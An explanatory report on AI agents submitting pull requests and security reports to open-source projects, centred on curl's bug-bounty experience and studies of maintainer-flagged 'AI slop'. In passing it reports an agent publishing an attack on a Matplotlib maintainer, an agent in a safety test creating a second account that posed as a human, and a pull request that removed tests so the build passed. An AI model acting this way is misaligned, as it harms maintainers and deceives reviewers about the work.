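# AI agents that submit code, bug reports and posts to open-source maintainers

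## How do outsiders contribute to open-source projects, and what does an AI agent change?

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, use, change and pass on under a public licence. Much commercial software depends on open-source programming languages, web servers and scientific libraries. Maintainers look after a project and decide whether to accept changes to its code, and many of them are volunteers. Anyone else can report a bug, propose a change or join the discussion. Since 2025 a growing share of these contributions has come from AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with tools. Some agents now write a change, submit it and answer the reviewer without any person reading the text first.

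Much of this activity takes place on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site that hosts code together with the discussion around it.

### An ordinary pull request

Suppose someone using a charting library notices that it prints dates wrongly along one axis. She opens an issue, a public post on the project's page describing the fault. A maintainer then does the triage, a first reading to decide whether the report deserves further work. The maintainer checks whether someone has already reported the fault, whether it can be reproduced, and whether the project wants it fixed. If the report is new, reproducible and worth fixing, the maintainer labels the issue and leaves it open for anyone who wants to work on it.

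The user decides to fix it herself. She cannot change the project's code directly, so she makes a fork, which is her own copy of the repository (the project's files and their history). She edits it and runs the tests on her computer. She then opens a pull request, a proposed change that GitHub displays line by line against the existing code, with a description and a space for comments. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) describes five roles that a pull request plays at once. It groups changes for testing and merging, gives reviewers a place to inspect them, records why the project accepted or refused them, records who proposed and approved them, and lets people without write access contribute.

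Automated checks start when the pull request arrives. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026) lists typical ones: a search for leftover to-do notes, a check for consistent formatting, and tests that the new code does not break existing functions. Developers call this continuous integration. Passing means only that none of the project's existing tests failed.

A maintainer still has to read the change. He may ask for a simpler solution, a missing test or an explanation, and the contributor revises and pushes again, sometimes over several weeks. The maintainer then merges the pull request into the project or closes it without merging. If he merges it, the fix goes out with the next release, and the maintainers look after it from then on.

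Open-source projects usually pay neither their maintainers nor their outside contributors. Some maintainers draw a salary from a company that relies on the software and some live partly on donations, but many work in their spare time. Ashley Wolf, who directs GitHub's open-source programmes, wrote in the company's February 2026 post *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* that people contribute for learning, visibility and the career benefit of having worked on widely used software.

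### A security report

People who find a security flaw report it privately, because a public issue would reveal it to attackers before a fix exists. They write to an address the project publishes for such reports, or use a private form on GitHub or a commercial reporting platform. A good report includes the affected version, how to trigger the flaw and what an attacker could gain.

A maintainer or a small security team then tries to reproduce the problem. This can take hours even when the report is wrong, because ruling out an attack may mean tracing every way data can reach the suspect code. If the flaw is real, the team prepares and tests a fix in private, often with the reporter's help, and obtains a CVE identifier, the catalogue number security staff use to refer to the flaw. On a date agreed with the reporter, the project releases the corrected version and an advisory that describes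 the problem and normally credits the finder. Users then have to install the update.

Some projects have a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting real security flaws. The finder receives the bounty, and the volunteer who read the report, wrote the fix and prepared the release typically gets none of it. Senders pay nothing if their report turns out to be false. A useful measure of such a reporting channel is its confirmed rate, the share of reports that the project accepts as real vulnerabilities.

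### What maintainers get besides code

Most outsiders contribute little code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Pinto and colleagues, which found that casual contributors made up 48.98% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but accounted for 1.73% of the commits (a commit is one saved set of changes). An experienced maintainer could often write a fix faster than they could review a newcomer's and explain what is wrong with it.

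Maintainers do the explaining anyway, partly because a few of those newcomers stay. In older research that Treude and Baltes draw on, project owners judged newcomers by their visible activity and gave some of them commit rights, which let them change the code directly. Newcomers also learn how the project works through review. According to @IT's *AIは企業が使うOSSを救うのか、壊すのか？* (2026), a Japanese summary of a GitHub analysis, GitHub sees a widening gap between the number of people who take part in projects and the number who feel ownership of them, and advises projects to lay out a path from contributor to reviewer to maintainer. That path begins with the first pull request, and a bad experience there can discourage people. Of those Steinmacher and colleagues surveyed after a project had turned down their pull requests, about 30% said the rejection had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing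 again.

Maintainers also come to trust contributors through these exchanges, and they read a change differently when they have seen the person's earlier work. A merged change needs someone who can answer for it later, when it breaks on another system or a lawyer asks where the code came from. The Linux kernel project formalised the legal part of this in 2004 with its Developer Certificate of Origin, which contributors use to state that they have the right to submit a change when they sign it off.

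For a long time, the work of contributing also served as a filter. Wolf writes that on the mailing lists projects used before GitHub, a newcomer had to subscribe, learn the customs, format a patch correctly and argue for it. This showed that the sender had engaged with the project, though it did not guarantee good code. It also shut people out, and many projects worked hard to lower the barrier. Maintainers dealt with waves of unhelpful reports from automated scanners long before generative AI. Wolf argues that the balance of effort has changed, because a model can now produce a plausible pull request in seconds, while reading one takes as long as it ever did.

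An agent also changes what a maintainer gains by explaining a project's conventions. A person may remember the explanation next month, but with an agent it stays in the text of one session, or at best in a notes file on somebody else's computer, and doesn't change the underlying model. If a person using the agent reads the review, much of the old value remains. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries who had experience of code review, and found that they did not reject AI-written pull requests as a class. Their willingness to spend time on one depended on whether it had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, a contributor who replied, and an identifiable owner after the merge. These are stated preferences, and reviewers facing a long queue may be less patient.

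### How a coding agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex adds a program around the model, often a command-line tool that a developer runs in a terminal. The developer types a task, and the program sends it to the model with a list of available tools, such as reading a file, editing a file or running a command. The model responds with a request to use one of them. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model responds without requesting a tool.

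To open a pull request, the agent runs much the same commands as the charting library's user would. It copies the repository, searches for the faulty function, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. A final command, often from GitHub's command-line tool, submits the result. GitHub checks the access token on the computer the agent is using and shows the pull request under the token's account.

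The loop can start without a person present. Operating systems have long had schedulers, which run a given command at set times, and several AI products now include one. For example, the developer Simon Willison (2026) told ChatGPT to check a GitHub repository every hour until a new version of Python appeared there, and then notify him. If the instruction were instead to look for open issues and submit fixes, the same setup would produce pull requests day and night. Long unsupervised runs became practical only recently. Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, told Turing Post that before about December 2025 users had to correct an agent constantly on any large task, and that afterwards they could give agents bigger tasks and let them run longer.

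OpenClaw packages these parts for people who want an agent that is always on. It is an open-source program that the developer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 under another name. An operator is the person or organisation that sets up an agent, gives it accounts and keeps it running. The operator installs OpenClaw on a home computer or a rented server and connects it to a language model, which usually comes from a separate company, the model provider. The operator can then write to the agent through a messaging app, and the agent can use the command line, a web browser and any account whose credentials the operator has supplied.

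The agent that published an attack on a Matplotlib maintainer in February 2026 ran on OpenClaw. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a timer that by default prompts the model about every half hour to check a list of standing tasks and do any that are due. It also stores the agent's instructions and memory in plain-text files and gives them to the model at the start of a session. One of these, SOUL.md or the "soul file", describes the agent's personality and rules. Because the agent has tools for editing files, it can rewrite its own soul file, and the changes affect its later sessions.

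Heavy use of this kind also strains the hosting site. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* (2026), a Turkish news article, reports that Steinberger complained that he kept hitting GitHub's limits on automated requests and that the system was not designed for agents.

### How much a person supervises

In the least automated case, a person asks a chatbot for a fix, copies the answer into a file and opens the pull request by hand. The person may understand all of the code or none of it, but still chose the project and decided to submit the fix.

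With a supervised agent, a person sets the task and the agent carries it out, and the amount of supervision varies. By default, Claude Code requires the user's permission before running most commands, but users can turn this off. A developer may read the finished change closely before submitting it or only glance at the summary, and may do either from one change to the next. Nobody reviews an unattended agent's actions before they take effect. Its operator may have written a general instruction weeks earlier and may learn of a pull request only when someone complains, if at all.

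The maintainer who receives a pull request sees an account name, a description, a set of changes and, later, replies to comments. An agent can produce all of these. Its operator normally supplies the account, but Willison reports that in a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent created its own GitHub account and then a second one that posed as another human user. Rahman and colleagues note that reviewers rarely know how each line was produced and infer it from cues such as disclosure, the description, the tests, the commit history and signs of manual adaptation. Several of these cues have lost their value. For example, a careful description used to suggest a careful author, but Willison thinks today's coding agents write very good ones.

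Some agents leave a mark, such as a line naming the agent as co-author of a commit, or a bot account that opens the pull request. The mark shows that somebody used an agent, but not whether anybody read the result. Users can also remove the co-author line or stop the tool from adding it, so a pull request without one may still come from an agent.

### How many pull requests agents open

According to the most widely repeated figure, agents open more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub. Treude and Baltes date it to June 2026, citing a news article from that month, but GitHub executives gave it for March. Rodriguez did so in the interview with Turing Post, and the podcast AI & I reports the same from its conversation with Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer. DonanımHaber, citing The Information, puts the number for September 2025 at about 4 million, so the volume roughly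 quadrupled in the six months to March.

GitHub published its annual report, Octoverse 2026, on 28 October. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), the report shows that pull requests that began as an agent's draft rose from 17% of the total in March to over 40% in September. There were 110 million of them in September, about six times the March number. That implies about 18 million in March, which fits what the executives said.

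Only a minority of these pull requests are unsolicited. The headline count includes pull requests to companies' private code as well as to open-source projects. Many developers also use pull requests to organise their own work. Willison says that most changes to his own projects now arrive as pull requests that he asked Claude Code or Codex to open. In September, according to @IT, 90% of pull requests with agent involvement were merged within two weeks, against about 86% of those with none detected. The rate for pull requests with agent involvement would probably be lower if strangers had sent most of them.

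Contributions from abroad, a rough proxy for contributions from strangers, have also grown far more slowly than agent pull requests overall. GitHub counts the pushes (uploads of commits) and pull requests that developers in one economy send to public repositories in another. Help Net Security's *Open-source collaboration is growing worldwide and putting pressure on maintainers* (2026) reports that this total rose by 16% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, the second-fastest quarterly growth since 2020. The proxy includes colleagues who work in different countries and misses strangers who live in the same one.

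Estimates for public code alone are lower than GitHub's 40%, but they miss agent work that carries no recognisable mark. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) looked for agents named as co-authors in a million critical open-source repositories and found them on 2% of pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), a running tracker, found agent marks on 21% of the public pull requests it had sampled up to the end of October. Neither figure separates a maintainer's own agent from a stranger's. Even if unsolicited pull requests from agents made up only 1% of September's total, there would have been 1.1 million of them that month.

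## Why did curl stop paying for bug reports, and what happened afterwards?

Security reports are useful for studying how AI affects maintainers, because a project has to decide whether each report is true. One of the fullest public records comes from curl, a command-line program that transfers data over the internet, and libcurl, the library that lets other programs do the same. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimates that it runs in about 30 billion installations, including phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. He has written about AI-generated security reports since January 2024, often with figures. His figures cover only curl, and he mostly relies on a report's style to judge whether its sender used AI.

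### The bounty and the first false reports

curl opened its bug bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a commercial reporting platform. The project paid $500 for a flaw of low severity and up to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026), an account of the talk Stenberg gave at the FOSDEM conference on 1 February 2026.

*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reported in July 2025 that curl's bug bounty had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws. The bounty ran for another six months, and *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) gives final totals of 87 flaws and over $100,000, or a little over $1,100 per flaw.

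Stenberg first complained about AI in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (January 2024), which discusses two reports. One sender claimed that the code changes for a still-secret flaw had leaked onto the internet, and mentioned having used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The changes belonged to older flaws that curl had already announced, so Stenberg closed the report quickly.

The second report took more work to check. Its sender claimed that curl's code for WebSocket connections had a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2024) notes that the sender rated its severity 8.6 and pointed to a call to strcpy, a function that copies text without checking its length. The call was real, and strcpy is dangerous if nothing else checks the length, but curl's code did check it. A maintainer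 has to find those checks and make sure that no route through the program avoids them. HackerOne told The Stack, a technology news site, that the sender may have found strcpy in the code and had a language model write both the report and the replies to curl's questions.

By the summer of 2025, curl was getting about two reports a week, and only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Stenberg said at FOSDEM that the proportion used to be about one in six. He classed about 20% of the 2025 reports as AI slop, the maintainers' term for low-value AI-generated material. Most of the false reports were therefore not obviously AI-generated. Stenberg called these "human slop" but suspected that many of them also involved AI.

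Three or four of the seven people on curl's security team read each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours per report. At a confirmation rate of 5%, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours reading reports for every real flaw it found. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he wrote that some of his colleagues might have three hours a week for it. Eight such reports arrived in the week before his July post.

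### Anatomy of a false report

In May 2025 someone reported that a malicious web server could crash curl over HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers and web servers use. In HTTP/3, several transfers, called streams, can share one connection. The sender claimed that a server could declare that stream 3 depended on stream 7 and stream 7 on stream 3, and that curl would then follow the loop, corrupt its memory and crash.

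The document looked professional. A surviving copy, HackerOne's *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025), names the affected version, curl 8.13.0, and rates the risk as high because an attacker could trigger the crash remotely and without logging in. It also includes advice to developers on hardening their software and a ready-made rule for detecting the attack with Suricata, a network monitoring program. Brockmeier adds that the sender supplied a proof of concept, a description of the test environment and output from GDB, a debugger that shows what a program was doing when it crashed.

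Most of this had no bearing on whether the flaw existed, since anyone can write a detection rule for an attack that doesn't work. The debugger output was the only direct evidence of a crash, and Stenberg eventually concluded that it was fake. The function the sender blamed did not exist in curl. The premise was also wrong, because stream dependencies are part of the older HTTP/2 standard, not HTTP/3.

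Searching the code for the function takes seconds, but failing to find it doesn't prove the report false. The sender might have miscopied the name, or the function might belong to one of the separate libraries curl uses for HTTP/3. If a maintainer dismisses a real memory error, every user stays exposed to it. To be sure, the maintainer has to build the right version with HTTP/3 enabled, try the proof of concept and read the code that handles streams. Stenberg said he had wasted "far too much time" on this report, and attributed that to inexperience.

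A maintainer can often shorten this work by asking a human reporter a question. According to Stenberg, if the sender passes the question to a chatbot, the reply contains an apology and a revised claim, which the maintainer also has to check.

### Declarations, bans and ridicule

curl first added a question to its submission form that asked whether the reporter had used AI. Stenberg said it worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting to it. Senders had nothing to gain from an honest yes, since it invited suspicion, and the team could not prove that a no was false.

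The team also banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day. HackerOne imposes a milder penalty by lowering a user's reputation score when a project closes a report as not applicable. The company pointed to such disincentives when The Stack asked about the WebSocket report, and said it was looking to automate more of the process. Stenberg wrote in July 2025 that the score matters only to people who already have standing on the platform. Newcomers can abandon a damaged account and start again. By then he had asked HackerOne for better tools more than once, though he admitted he didn't know exactly what it should change.

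His third method was ridicule. Stenberg kept a public list of the worst reports and mocked some of them on social media. He told the FOSDEM audience that this had some effect, but not enough to stop the reports. It could only deter people who followed the project or cared about the name they had used. His weekly mail *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a long discussion with a sender who accused him of ruining their professional life. He thought this was exaggerated, since he knew only an alias, but conceded that the person might be a teenager who had made one mistake. He still defended mocking people who report flaws they don't understand and can't reproduce.

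### The sender's arithmetic

By then Stenberg had decided that the money was part of the problem. Let *p* be the sender's chance of getting paid, *R* the reward and *c* the cost of producing and sending the report. Sending is worthwhile whenever

*p* × *R* > *c*.

The time that maintainers spend reading the report appears nowhere in this condition.

A hypothetical example shows how language models changed the incentive to send reports. The $500 reward is real, and the other numbers are invented. Suppose a careful report once took two days of work, which the sender valued at $400. Sending it made financial sense only if the chance of payment was above 80%. A sender with a chatbot might spend $1 in time and fees, so any chance above 0.2% is enough. If three maintainers each spend an hour on the report and value the hour at $50, it costs them $150. If each report has a 1% chance of earning the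 reward, a hundred reports would identify one real flaw on average. The senders would spend $100 and collect $500, and the maintainers would lose $15,000 worth of time.

A larger reward makes a report worth sending even when it is less likely to earn the money. A 1% chance at curl's top reward of $10,000 is worth $100, and Stenberg blamed that reward for the number of reports that senders called critical.

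The same condition helps explain why the earlier measures did so little. A ban raises *c* only by the trouble of opening a new account. A refundable fee would be a much stronger deterrent. If the project keeps a $10 deposit when a report is false, a sender with a 1% chance of being right loses about $5.90 per report on average, while someone who is 90% sure still expects to gain almost $450. Stenberg considered a fee in July 2025 but disliked it because it seemed hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone, neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for it, and handling money is a nuisance. The remaining option was to change the reward.

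The calculation assumes that senders know how poor their chances are, and many apparently did not. Stenberg thought a lot of them believed they were helping, because advertising had persuaded them that a chatbot could find security flaws. He warned in the same post that such people might carry on without a reward. At FOSDEM, an audience member said their project had seen a 600% increase in these reports even though it had never offered a bounty.

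### The end of payments

In the week before Stenberg's mail of 16 January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours, bringing the year's total to twenty. Some described real bugs, but it took the team a good while to establish that none described a vulnerability.

The bounty ended on 31 January. In its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blames bounties for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Stenberg hoped serious researchers would keep reporting flaws without payment.

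curl left HackerOne at the same time and took reports through GitHub's private reporting form instead. It went back after a month. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, listed fifteen shortcomings of GitHub's system. The team could not publish invalid reports, which it does as a matter of openness. It could not label reports or discuss one out of the sender's sight, and GitHub sent the full text of each report by ordinary email, which risked revealing a flaw early. From 1 March curl accepted reports on HackerOne again, still without paying for them.

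The effect of ending the payments is unclear. On 4 February Stenberg posted that early data suggested it "may not make much difference". By the time he announced the return to HackerOne, curl was receiving substantially fewer reports, but he couldn't tell whether people had lost interest or had not yet found the new address.

### From false reports to useful ones

The reports were better when the HackerOne form reopened in March. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), posted on 22 April, declared the slop problem over. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and the share confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to between 15 and 16%, equal to or slightly above its 2024 level. More of the remaining reports than before described real bugs with no security consequences. In November he estimated that such bugs made up about 43% of the year's reports so far. Together with the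 confirmed vulnerabilities, this meant that nearly 60% of reports identified something that needed fixing.

By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. It had received twenty in the first sixteen days of January, a similar rate, so by these figures volume had changed little since the last weeks of the bounty. The main difference was that far more of the reports were correct.

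Senders were still using AI. Stenberg wrote in April that almost every report involved it, and in the autumn that every one of the hundreds received in recent months did. When a reader asked what curl had done to improve the quality, he replied, under his account name bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But curl had just abolished its bounty, and that may well have driven off some careless senders. Still, other projects noticed the same improvement that spring, which a decision by curl alone cannot explain. The content of the reports also suggests that the tools got better. Many reports now come with a reproducer, a small program or set of steps that triggers the fault. Making one used to be among the hardest parts of reporting a bug, and Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two.

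Much of the best work came from specialists. Engineers at Aisle, a company that uses AI to look for security flaws, spent about a year on curl and found 35 vulnerabilities that the project later published, more than any other group or person has found. Stenberg credits both the tools and the skilled people who check the output.

The models still tend to report ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. In May someone with access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws, used it to scan curl and sent Stenberg a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, of low severity, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* (Stenberg,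 2026) says the curl team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

The distinction between a vulnerability and an ordinary bug isn't always clear to maintainers either. In *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg described confirming a vulnerability and then deciding that it was just a bug.

The largest batch came from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches the code of open-source projects that sign up for it. curl joined at the end of October, and on 5 November the service emailed a list of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. As Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five of them, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. In the remaining case, curl's code was correct, and the proposed patch would have introduced the flaw that the report described.

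Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real bugs, but only 11% counted as vulnerabilities. That is below the rate for outside reports earlier in the year, though the two rates are not quite comparable, because by November curl had started to reject far-fetched cases that it would previously have accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities.

### Why accurate reports can mean more work

The team can close a false report once it has disproved it, but a true one still needs a fix and an advisory. In a May 2026 post, *The pressure*, Stenberg also mentioned having to judge how serious the flaw is and work out which version introduced it. Publishing a fix brings more reports, because other researchers run their own models over it to look for similar flaws that curl missed.

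In another invented example, the first reading of a report takes the team 4 hours, a confirmed vulnerability takes 20 more, and an ordinary bug takes 3 more. If seven reports arrive in a week and all are false, they take 28 hours. If 15% are vulnerabilities and 43% are bugs, they take about 58 hours, so better reports roughly double the work even though the number of reports is the same. A good reproducer would shorten the first reading, but the team would still have to do the later stages.

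The curl team is small. About 25 people came to the project's annual meeting in Prague in May, and only five of them were curl maintainers, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). In *The pressure*, Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on security reports and working more than ever, up from a normal week of about 50 hours. For the first time, his wife had told him she was concerned about his hours. He also worried about his teammates and described the mental strain of a growing list of possible security holes that nobody had yet examined.

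The security reports also delayed people who had contributed code. In *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg said that security reports had kept him from reviewing waiting pull requests, and that he had apologised to curl's mailing list for not merging more of them.

Some readers advised him to ignore anything made with AI. He replied in the autumn that a real vulnerability endangers users no matter how it was found. A few of the developers also sell support for curl and have a contractual duty to their customers. Refusing to recognise minor flaws would not help much either, because if curl declines to assign a CVE identifier to a genuine vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another body will assign one.

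A report that curl received in September supports Stenberg's position. Luna Tong of Anthropic had used OSS Scanner to find a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated its severity high, the first such rating since October 2023. Stenberg thought a successful attack was very unlikely and a crash far more likely. Even so, the project shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six to get the fix out. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that version 8.23.0, due on 14 October, would fix this flaw and 21 less serious ones.

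The previous record was eighteen vulnerabilities in one release, set in June, according to *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). In April, Stenberg had predicted close to 50 published vulnerabilities for all of 2026. By mid-November curl had confirmed 81, the same number he gave for the bounty's first six years.

### A month off, then public reports

In June the maintainers decided to stop taking vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) told anyone who found a flaw to wait until 3 August, and promised that customers with paid support contracts would get normal service. curl assigns CVE identifiers, and the rules for organisations that do so require a response to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg accepted the risk of missing that deadline, and nothing urgent came up.

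The maintainers felt relieved within days. They reviewed pull requests, returned to neglected parts of the code and took holidays. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *What the bliss taught us* that the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He did not yet know whether attackers had taken advantage of it, though he would have been surprised if they had. No company bought a support contract to keep its access to the team in July, so he concluded that commercial users weren't worried.

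Stenberg had feared that many saved-up reports would arrive in August. The first came half an hour after the form reopened, but *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) counted only seven in the first week, one of them a genuine vulnerability of low severity. *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) reported the same figures for a week in spring. Either the senders hadn't saved up their findings, or many had found the same ones and only the first to find each one reported it.

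The break did not change the workload, and by October Stenberg said the key maintainers were overloaded again. Since 26 October curl has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity openly, as ordinary issues on GitHub. Only high and critical ones stay private on HackerOne. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below the high level, so most of the work is now public. Anyone can challenge a flaw's severity, write the patch or check it. Attackers can read the reports too, and Stenberg acknowledges that this gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw. He doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he hopes more people will share it.

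### Did other projects see the same change?

In April Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other maintainers had noticed a rise in the volume and quality of reports. People from 27 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python, Django, git and Wireshark, said they had. He called the poll unscientific. Only people who happened to see his question replied, and the list contains no figures, so it shows that the change reached well beyond curl but not how large it was elsewhere. Stenberg is also on the security teams of a few other projects, which took no break in July, and he saw little sign of a slowdown there.

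There is less evidence about bounty platforms. HackerOne's comments to The Stack concern the earlier, false reports, and Stenberg's figures cover only one of HackerOne's many clients. Neither source shows whether the share of reports that are confirmed has recovered at programmes that still pay. curl's share recovered after it stopped paying, so its experience does not show what a bounty would attract now that the tools are better.

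People also disagree about how long the surge in reports will last. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, commented under the April post that AI tools were clearing a backlog of old bugs, some more than ten years old. He expected a few busy weeks or months, then fewer reports. Stenberg was less sure, because developers introduce new flaws whenever they fix old ones or add features. So far, curl's numbers give little support to the HAProxy developer's prediction. The project had confirmed or published about 30 vulnerabilities by late May and 81 by mid-November, so the monthly rate rose after May, despite a month's break and a stricter definition of what counts as a vulnerability.

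## How many unwanted AI pull requests arrive, and who pays for them?

By April 2026, accurate security reports had mostly replaced false ones at curl. But that spring, maintainers of popular projects labelled more pull requests as AI slop than ever before, and the number stayed high into the summer.

Nobody has a complete count of unwanted pull requests. GitHub records whether a project merged or closed a pull request, but a closed one may contain good code that arrived just after someone else had fixed the same problem. Some researchers have searched for pull requests that maintainers complained about, while others have measured how many of the pull requests marked as an agent's work were merged. Agents' work looks mostly worthless in the first kind of study and mostly useful in the second. Much of the difference is due to who sent the pull requests in each sample.

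### Pull requests that maintainers label as slop

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had rejected as slop. Some maintainers mark these by putting the word in the title, and others attach a label. The researchers searched titles for "slop", "ai junk" and "ai spam", and labels for similar terms, and found 1,959 matches up to the end of July 2026. One of them read the matches and removed 173 because the word meant something else in that project or a bot had opened the pull request, which left 1,786.

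The earliest dates from July 2024. No month before October 2025 had more than 13. There were 62 in January 2026, 342 in May, 327 in June and 335 in July.

All of them were in 76 of the 10,000 repositories, and half of those repositories had fewer than five. Two projects accounted for about 42% of the total. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for working with AI models, had 454, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, had 291.

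The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 accounts. Most of these accounts sent only one, although the busiest sent 52. Click's 291 came from 256 accounts. A maintainer who bans each offender would therefore prevent few later pull requests.

Most of the pull requests looked ordinary. The median one changed two files, added 33 lines and deleted two. Raskin and colleagues compare this with a study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools, in which the median also had two changed files and a single commit. Two thirds of the flagged pull requests referred to an existing issue, so the sender or their agent had apparently picked a task from the project's own list. Senders disclosed AI use at the outset in only 13.9% of the flagged pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked.

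Projects merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests (0.6%), compared with about 85% in the older study. The comparison is of limited use because maintainers mostly apply the label to pull requests they have decided to reject, and a bad one that passed review would not carry it.

Maintainers closed half of the unmerged pull requests within about six hours after they were opened. Those six hours include any time when the maintainer was asleep or at work, so they don't show how long anyone spent reading.

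The researchers also recorded why maintainers had flagged or closed each pull request. They coded about 1,600 reasons, and the largest group, with 439, was for cases where the maintainer gave no reason. That is a little over a quarter of the coded reasons, and about a tenth if Transformers and Click are left out, although Raskin and colleagues describe it as most of the pull requests. They suggest that tired maintainers may have stopped explaining their decisions, though a project might also have a policy of not replying.

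The stated reasons included 141 breaches of the project's AI policy. In 122 cases the change made no sense to the maintainer, in 92 it seemed pointless, and in 76 it duplicated another open pull request. A few changes tampered with the checks. One pull request to Uptime Kuma, a website-monitoring program, removed the automated test configuration, which made the build pass.

In 117 cases the maintainer wrote only that the pull request looked AI-generated. Inexperienced people who used no AI may have written some of these. Only 4.1% of authors protested, which suggests that the labels are usually right. This evidence is weak, though, because a discouraged newcomer may leave without protesting.

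The researchers treat their total as a lower bound. Many projects close unwanted pull requests without a label, use other words for them or delete them, and seven pull requests disappeared between data collection and reading. The growth over time is harder to interpret, because maintainers may have started to label pull requests that they would previously have closed without comment. "AI slop" became a common expression during 2025, and *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) notes that Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year. The researchers also didn't compare the flagged pull requests with the total each project received, so the study can't show what share was unwanted.

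### Lower merge rates for one-time contributors

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses more than two million pull requests and issues from 294 widely used projects. It does not rely on labels, and it includes submissions whether or not anyone suspected AI. The title compares the flood of AI submissions to a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many computers send a website so many requests that it cannot serve its real visitors.

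AI coding tools reached every project at about the same time, so the researchers had no unaffected group to compare with and estimated one instead. They fitted a statistical model to the trend in each measure in the years before 2025 and used it to project what would have happened if nothing had changed. They then compared this projection, called the counterfactual, with what did happen.

The number of pull requests rose in 2025 and the proportion merged fell. The fall was sharpest among one-time contributors, whose merge rate was 18.18% below the model's counterfactual estimate. This is a relative difference, so if the estimate were 50 merges per 100 pull requests, the actual number would be about 41.

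The method attributes any break in the trend to AI, including changes that had other causes. Developers quoted in the same work say that people are collecting contributions to improve their CVs in a difficult job market. That could have increased careless pull requests even without AI.

A lower merge rate also doesn't prove that the code got worse. Reviewers with too much to read may close good pull requests along with bad ones, which would hurt sincere newcomers. Afroz and colleagues also read a mailing list for people who mentor newcomers to open source, and some of its messages describe this happening. One project had stopped assigning issues to newcomers, and another had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years. Several groups within the Python community were taking the year off because of burnout.

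A mentor on the list wrote that reviewing beginners' mistakes used to be enjoyable, because the mistakes came from a real effort to learn, but now felt like "free work for robots". Another could once tell from a patch what had confused its author, but found that a language model hid those gaps in understanding. The researchers selected discussions about AI contributions, so these messages come from people with a complaint to make. They still explain how a large number of poor pull requests could hurt people who never sent one. GitHub acknowledged the same risk in February, writing that restrictions can disproportionately affect first-time contributors acting in good faith.

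### Why other studies find high acceptance rates

Studies that identify pull requests by a mark the agent leaves report much more favourable results. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests from 157 open-source projects whose descriptions included the line that Claude Code adds by default. They dated from February to April 2025, the tool's first two months. The projects merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of 567 pull requests without that line by the same people in the same projects. Reviewers or authors revised both groups about equally often before the merge.

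Projects turned down 16.2% of the agent's pull requests and 9.0% of the others, a gap of seven percentage points. That gap is substantial, but the pull requests that maintainers had flagged did far worse, with only 0.6% merged.

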